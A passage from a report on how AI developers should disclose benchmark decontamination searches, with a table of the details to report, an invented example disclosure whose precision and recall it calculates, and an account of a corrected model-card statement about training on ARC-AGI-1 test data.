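| Data searched | Copies may be in fine-tuning data that the search skipped | Training corpus, with no breakdown by stage |
| Fields matched | Matching questions with answers misses pages that have only the question | Question-answer pairs for exact matches; not stated for 20-grams |
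| n and its unit | They set the shortest copy that the search can find | 20 tokens |
| Normalisation | Formatting can hide a copy | Not stated |
| Threshold | It determines how much of an item can remain | Five pairs, or 40% of an unstated total |
| Encoder and judge | Similarity scores differ between encoders, and judges differ in what they accept | None mentioned |
| Languages | An English search misses translations | Not stated |
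| Counts removed | They show how widespread the matches were | Not stated |
| Hand-checked error rate | It shows how many duplicates the search probably missed | Not stated |

Developers should report how many test items were affected as well as how many documents they removed. Their error rate should cover misses as well as false alarms. They can estimate misses by adding altered copies of test items to a sample of the data and counting how many the search finds, much as NVIDIA did.

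Here is an invented disclosure that would meet these requirements:

> We searched all pretraining and fine-tuning data for the benchmark's 1,000 questions, without their answer options, after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation and LaTeX markup. We retrieved any text that shared eight consecutive words with a question or had an embedding similarity to it of at least 0.6, measured with encoder E, which covers English, Spanish and Chinese. We used judge model J to check these pairs. We removed 2,310 documents, which matched 140 questions. Two people checked 200 of the pairs J had flagged and rejected 12. The search found 240 of 300 paraphrases and translations we had added as a test.

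A reader could use this disclosure to calculate a precision of about 94% and a recall of about 80% on the kinds of rewriting tested. It reveals almost nothing about the rest of the training data, so a developer could publish it and keep that data private.

Developers should also name any benchmark material that they deliberately trained on. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic stated that it had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. It later corrected the card to say that the training data also included the public test set, and replaced a chart of scores on that set with scores on a separate set that the model had not trained on.
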